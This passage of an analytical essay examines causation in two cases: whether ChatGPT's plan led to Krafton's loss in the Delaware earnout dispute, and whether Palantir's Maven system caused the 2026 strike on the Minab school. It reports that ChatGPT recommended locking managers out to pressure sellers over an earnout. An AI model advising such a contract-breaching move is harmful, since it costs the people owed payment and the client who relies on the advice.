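The third link is much stronger. If Krafton had left the managers in place and let them release the game, Fortis would have had no breach of contract to prove. But Will found two breaches, the dismissals and the seizure of control, and either would have been enough for Krafton to lose. So even if the Steam lockout was entirely ChatGPT's idea, the defeat depended on the plan only if, without it, Krafton would have neither dismissed the managers nor taken control some other way. If one puts the chance of that at 20%, the chance that the defeat depended on the plan is also about 20%.

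That figure is only a guess. It is easier to show that the plan contributed to the defeat than that Krafton would have won without it, because we can trace the plan's advice on publishing rights to the Steam lockout, and the lockout to the ruling.

ChatGPT could also have contributed to the defeat by giving the other side evidence. But if Krafton had sent the same dismissal letters and Kim had never used ChatGPT, Krafton would almost certainly still have lost, because its reasons for the dismissals failed on grounds that did not depend on the chats. Its original reason, the early release, was not a cause that the contract recognised. Its later reasons failed because it had known about the founders' reduced roles and because the downloads were not meant to deceive anyone.

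The chats mattered mainly as evidence of motive. Krafton discovered the downloads only after it had dismissed the managers, so it had to prove that the downloads were a valid cause for dismissal and that it would have dismissed the managers because of them. Will didn't believe Krafton's witnesses on the second point, citing Project X, Park's warning and Kim's Slack message about ChatGPT's answer. But she had already found that the downloads were not a valid cause, so Krafton would have lost even if she had believed the witnesses.

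She also had plenty of other evidence of motive, including the earnout forecasts, Kim's messages about being a pushover and Yoon's remark about a takeover. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Reinstates CEO After AI-Aided Earnout Takeover* (2026) says that she cited extensive AI-generated evidence. But the two sides submitted 1,538 joint exhibits, and she quotes ChatGPT's output at length from only one of them.

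The chats could have mattered more in the second phase, when the court would have had to decide whether Krafton's main purpose was to deprive the sellers of the earnout. Krafton would have found it awkward to explain a plan that discussed an "earn-out freeze". It may have settled partly to avoid having to do so, but the game's sales had also made the earnout much harder to dispute.

### Was the advice poor when ChatGPT gave it?

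Krafton's defeat doesn't show that ChatGPT's advice was bad. ChatGPT's first answer was good. It matched Park's warning, and Kim could have followed it by letting the studio release the game in August and paying whatever the sales required.

The plan was much worse, and anyone who read the contract carefully in June 2025 could have seen why. The contract gave the three managers control over launches, so locking them out of Steam was likely to breach the contract. It also stated that money would not be an adequate remedy for a breach and that the parties could ask a court to enforce its terms. Krafton therefore risked a claim for damages and a court order putting the managers back in control. The plan recommended legal memos and outside advice, but its summary didn't say to wait for them before locking anyone out.

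Even a modest discount on a $191.8 million payment might have been worth some legal risk, and the lockout did bring Gill to the negotiating table. But to recommend that gamble responsibly, an adviser would have to estimate the chance of losing in court and the cost of a loss, and the summary contains neither estimate. Even with good odds, the plan would still have pressured people to give up money that Krafton had agreed to pay if they met their targets.

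Krafton also made the plan worse by telling fans that the founders were considering an invitation when they were not. The summary recommended talking about quality and trust, but it did not recommend making that false claim.

ChatGPT's share of the fault depends partly on what Kim told it. If he gave it the contract, it failed to act on the clause about control. If he didn't, it should have asked for the contract before recommending a lockout. Kim can't easily claim that the plan misled him, because Park had sent him that clause on 2 June, the same day she and ChatGPT both told him the earnout would be hard to avoid.

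## Did an AI system cause the strike on the school in Minab?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), on land that had once been part of the base. American planners had used Palantir's Maven Smart System, a military platform with AI features, to prepare their targets, and critics soon asked whether AI had picked the school.

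Nobody has published a final count of the dead. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, lists 120 pupils, 26 school staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic, a total of 156. A UN fact-finding mission also counted at least 156, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), which relays Iran's Press TV, gives 168. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 in March.

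The UN mission reported in September that the school building was the intended point of impact. Any case for blaming the software that helped to prepare the target list depends on this finding, because the list would hardly matter if a missile aimed at the base had gone astray. The finding doesn't imply that the planners knew they were aiming at a school.

The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission considered the school clearly identifiable. Human Rights Watch explains that the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target, and the mission concluded that the US had not done so. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports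 that the US State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, linked the damage to an American attack when he spoke to the House of Representatives. ABC Color reported that, as of 27 November, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry.

### How the accounts changed

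By 11 March, Pentagon investigators had examined whether AI models or other software were to blame, according to The New York Times (2026). The newspaper also reported that Centcom officers had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had not treated Iran's navy as a top priority.

A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They thought the base had probably come from a target list that the US had compiled over decades. Analysts had then missed changes in satellite images, and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the targeting database. On this account, the military mainly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites it already knows about.

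In September, Bloomberg published an account, also carried by the Los Angeles Times, from officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. The officials agreed that the intelligence was out of date but gave Maven a larger role. They said the site was entered into Maven under its old classification as an IRGC facility and came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. They also said some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

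The two accounts are easier to reconcile than "humans, not AI" suggests, because both trace the wrong classification to people. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at the imagery or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. But if an AI-enabled system was already handling the target, that argument doesn't explain why the system failed to catch the error.

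The meaning of "recommended" is also unclear here, because Maven can suggest targets but staff also use it to plan strikes by clicking and dragging. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets. It is therefore plausible that software ranked the Minab site highly, but a person using Maven could also have chosen it.

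Iran has gone further, telling the UN Security Council on 24 November that the US had used Maven and Anthropic's AI model Claude to prioritise targets and provide strike coordinates on the day of the attack, according to Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026). Military Times says that Claude ranks targets within Maven and drafts legal justifications for strikes. But The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says that a chatbot was apparently not decisive in choosing them.

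Maven's general record can't show whether it caused the Minab strike. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that civilian harm increased in Somalia after the US introduced AI into its targeting there, and finds no evidence that AI reduced it. Military Times cites Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. This record is relevant to whether the military should use such systems, but the mistake in Minab was an old classification of a known site, and nothing published suggests that Maven misread an image of it.

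### Six candidate causes

The last of the three links, from the decision to the outcome, was the hardest to establish in the devaluation case but is the easiest in Minab, because the missiles plainly killed the people in the school. The first link is also fairly clear, since the site entered Maven as a military facility. Most of the uncertainty is about what would have changed the decision to strike.

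| Candidate cause | Would the strike on the school have been prevented without it? | What is still unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The uncorrected database entry | Very probably | How many people would have died in attacks on the base next door |
| The 2019 note in an unconnected system | Possibly | What the note said, and whether anyone would have acted on it |
| The compressed schedule | Unclear | Whether anyone would have used extra time to check this site |
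| Maven's recommendation | Probably not | How highly the site ranked, and whether planners would have chosen it themselves |
| The missing civilian-harm review | Officials say this is unclear | Whether the reviewers would have found the school |
| Human approval | Yes | Who approved the target, and what they saw |

The database entry is the strongest candidate for the cause of the strike on the school. Military experts told Albergotti that a site identified as a school would have come off the target list. Nobody would then have aimed two missiles at the school, but the US would probably still have attacked the base, which was less than 100 yards away, so a correct entry might not have saved everyone.

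An analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Even if the two had been connected, someone would have had to read the note, realise that the changes meant there was a school, and correct the entry. If each step had a 70% chance, the chance of a correction would be about 34%. If the note mentioned a school, the second step would be almost certain and the chance would rise to about 49%. A note about new walls would have been easier to dismiss, because the base was changing too. A satellite image from December 2025 shows extended walls, new gates and probable new guard positions in the IRGC compound, according to Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026).

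The US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials say the order for such a large attack left less time to finalise them. But a wall separated the school from the base by 2017, so the military had years to correct the entry before that order. A few more days would have helped only if someone had used them to recheck the site.

A fresh look might have been enough, since the December image shows people in front of the school. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* says that targeting officials relied on satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. That would date the images to around 2019, yet a commercial image from 2018 already shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Either the officials' images were older or less clear than that one, or someone looked at the school and didn't recognise it, in which case newer images might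 not have helped.

Planners would probably have chosen the site without Maven, because the IRGC's navy was high on Centcom's list of priorities and the database classified the site as one of the navy's facilities. Officials say that preparing a target list used to take staff hours and that Maven reduced much of the work to minutes, but a delay of hours would probably not have saved the school. The old target list therefore resembles the silent adviser, since it was a backup that could have led to the same decision.

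The best argument that the strike depended on Maven is that Maven let the military attack more targets at once. According to NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours*, Cooper said the campaign was twice the scale of the "shock and awe" attack on Iraq. If the US could have hit only half as many targets on the first day without Maven, and the site ranked in the bottom half of the list, the school would not have been hit that day. A delay could have saved many lives, because the first bombs had fallen only about an hour before the strike and the children were still in class. After a few days of war, the building would probably have been empty.

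The IRGC's navy was a priority, so the top half of the list seems more likely. On the public evidence, Maven's recommendation was probably part of the process that produced the strike, but the strike probably didn't depend on it.

The Pentagon also had specialists in preventing civilian harm, but none of them reviewed the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut their numbers by roughly 90%, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Officials told Bloomberg that the site was not reviewed because of the cuts and also because of a decision not to involve the team in planning. If that decision would have kept out even a full team, reversing the cuts alone would not have led to a review. Even on a team of ten, each person would have had more than 100 targets to review. Such reviews had become routine, though not mandatory, and officials say it is unclear whether one would have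 raised doubts about the Minab site.

Human approval was a but-for cause of the strike, which would not have happened if the commander had refused. But this is weak evidence of fault, because a commander who saw only the old classification would have had no obvious reason to refuse. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and launch crews have traditionally taken part in such decisions too. Albergotti writes that a reviewer who noticed something odd would normally have asked for a computer-vision check, which compares images for changes, but that it is unclear whether anyone did so here.

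### Was Maven's silence a cause?

Maven apparently gave no warning that the entry was out of date. If it had, and someone had acted on the warning, the missiles would not have hit the school, so the missing warning also passes the but-for test. But many other people and systems failed to give one too. As with the unmentioned foreign reserves earlier, we need some idea of what was normal to decide which omissions count as causes.

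People disagree about what was normal in this case. Palantir says that finding bad intelligence was not its job. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts told Bloomberg that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data it puts into Maven. By that standard, it was normal for Maven to give no warning, and the abnormal event was the failure to correct the database. But some Maven users expected it to warn them. The same two people said that users of such tools often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract.

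The fact that staff expected Maven to warn them about old data shouldn't be enough to make the lack of a warning a cause. Otherwise, anyone could turn a tool into a cause by trusting it to do something it was never meant to do. It also matters why staff expected a warning, which the officials say isn't clear. If a training course told them that Maven checked the age of its data, they had good reason to expect a warning, and there is a strong case for calling the lack of one a cause, whatever the contract required. That case is much weaker if staff simply assumed that Maven checked, and their assumption is then a better explanation.

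Maven could also have contributed to the strike by making people less likely to check. Suppose a reviewer usually looks at the date of an image but skips this step because they believe Maven has done it. The reviewer made the omission but would not have made it without Maven, even if Maven worked exactly as its contract required. To show that this happened in Minab, an investigator would have to find someone who handled the site and skipped a check for that reason, and show that the check would have revealed the school. General complaints about overreliance don't establish either point.

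### The check that Palantir added later

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies or reasons to rule the target out. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies.

This suggests that automatic checking was technically possible, because Palantir had it working within about seven months, but it is much weaker evidence that Maven was at fault. After so much criticism, Palantir would probably have added the check either way. If the chance of adding it was 90% assuming the lack of a warning from Maven contributed to the strike, and 70% assuming it did not, the likelihood ratio is about 1.3. That would raise the probability that it contributed from 50% to only 56%. American courts generally don't let claimants use a later repair to prove that the original design was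 defective, although they may admit it to show that the repair was feasible.

The new function's existence also doesn't show that it would have caught this mistake. Its designers already knew about Minab and what kind of error to look for. The function could have used the 2019 note only if it could search the system where the analyst had left the note. Otherwise, it would have needed recent images or public information, such as the school's website.

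The Pentagon could test this by restoring the data as they stood on 27 February and running the new check on the whole target list. The number of false alarms would matter as much as whether the check flagged the school. Staff could have examined 50 flagged targets out of 1,000 by hand, but if the check had flagged 600, they would probably have ignored most of the warnings.

### Anonymous officials and missing records

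Most of what is known about Maven's part in the strike comes from people who asked not to be named. The officials in Bloomberg's account worked on the inquiry, so they are well placed to know what its files contain. They said that Centcom's team fell from ten people to one and that nobody on the team reviewed the site. Both statements are specific enough that they could be checked against the full report.

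Their explanations deserve more caution. "Overreliance" is a judgment about why people acted, and officials may prefer to blame software or staff cuts rather than their colleagues. Palantir has an interest in denying fault. Much of what Albergotti's sources described was how targeting normally works, not what happened with this target.

Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* and The Free Press Journal both retell Bloomberg's account, so the three reports are close to a single piece of evidence. The claim that the data were outdated has better support, because several news organisations reported it in March. One was Reuters, whose two sources are cited in The Times of Israel's *US may have struck Iranian girls’ school after using outdated data*. However, the organisations' sources may all have relied on the same preliminary findings.

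A few records would show much more about Maven's share:

- **Maven's log for the site** should reveal whether software or a person proposed the target, how highly it ranked, and whether reviewers could see the age of the data.
- **Earlier versions of Centcom's target list** could show whether planners had already chosen the site for an opening attack before they used Maven. If they had, the recommendation probably made no difference.
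- **The 2019 note** would show whether the analyst had recognised a school or only some building work.
- **Contracts, training materials and messages to Palantir's support staff** could explain why people expected Maven to flag old data.
- **Approval records** would identify who reviewed the target, what they opened and how long they spent on it.

The Pentagon presumably holds most of these. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the inquiry's report had been nearly complete for several months. But The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a July CNN report that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike. Iran says it has submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries, but courts rarely force the US government to reveal military secrets.

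### "A cascade of preventable failures"

Officials involved in the inquiry described the strike as the result of a cascade of preventable failures. Even if they are right about every failure, avoiding some of them might not have saved the school.

Suppose four people review a target, and each has a 50% chance of noticing a school, independently of the others. All four will miss it one time in 16. If they do, a fifth independent reviewer would still have a 50% chance of noticing the school, so leaving out that review could easily have been a cause of the strike.

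Now suppose all four reviewers rely on the same database entry, so that if one misses the school, they all do. The mistake gets through half the time, and leaving out a fifth reviewer who relies on the same entry makes no difference, because that reviewer would miss it too. An official could describe the failures in either case as a cascade.

Minab looks more like the second case, because the planners and Maven apparently used the same wrong classification. The civilian-harm team might have been an exception, since it maps the civilians around a target and could have found the school's website that way. An automatic check of public sources might have found the website too, but one that only reread the database entry would have repeated the mistake.
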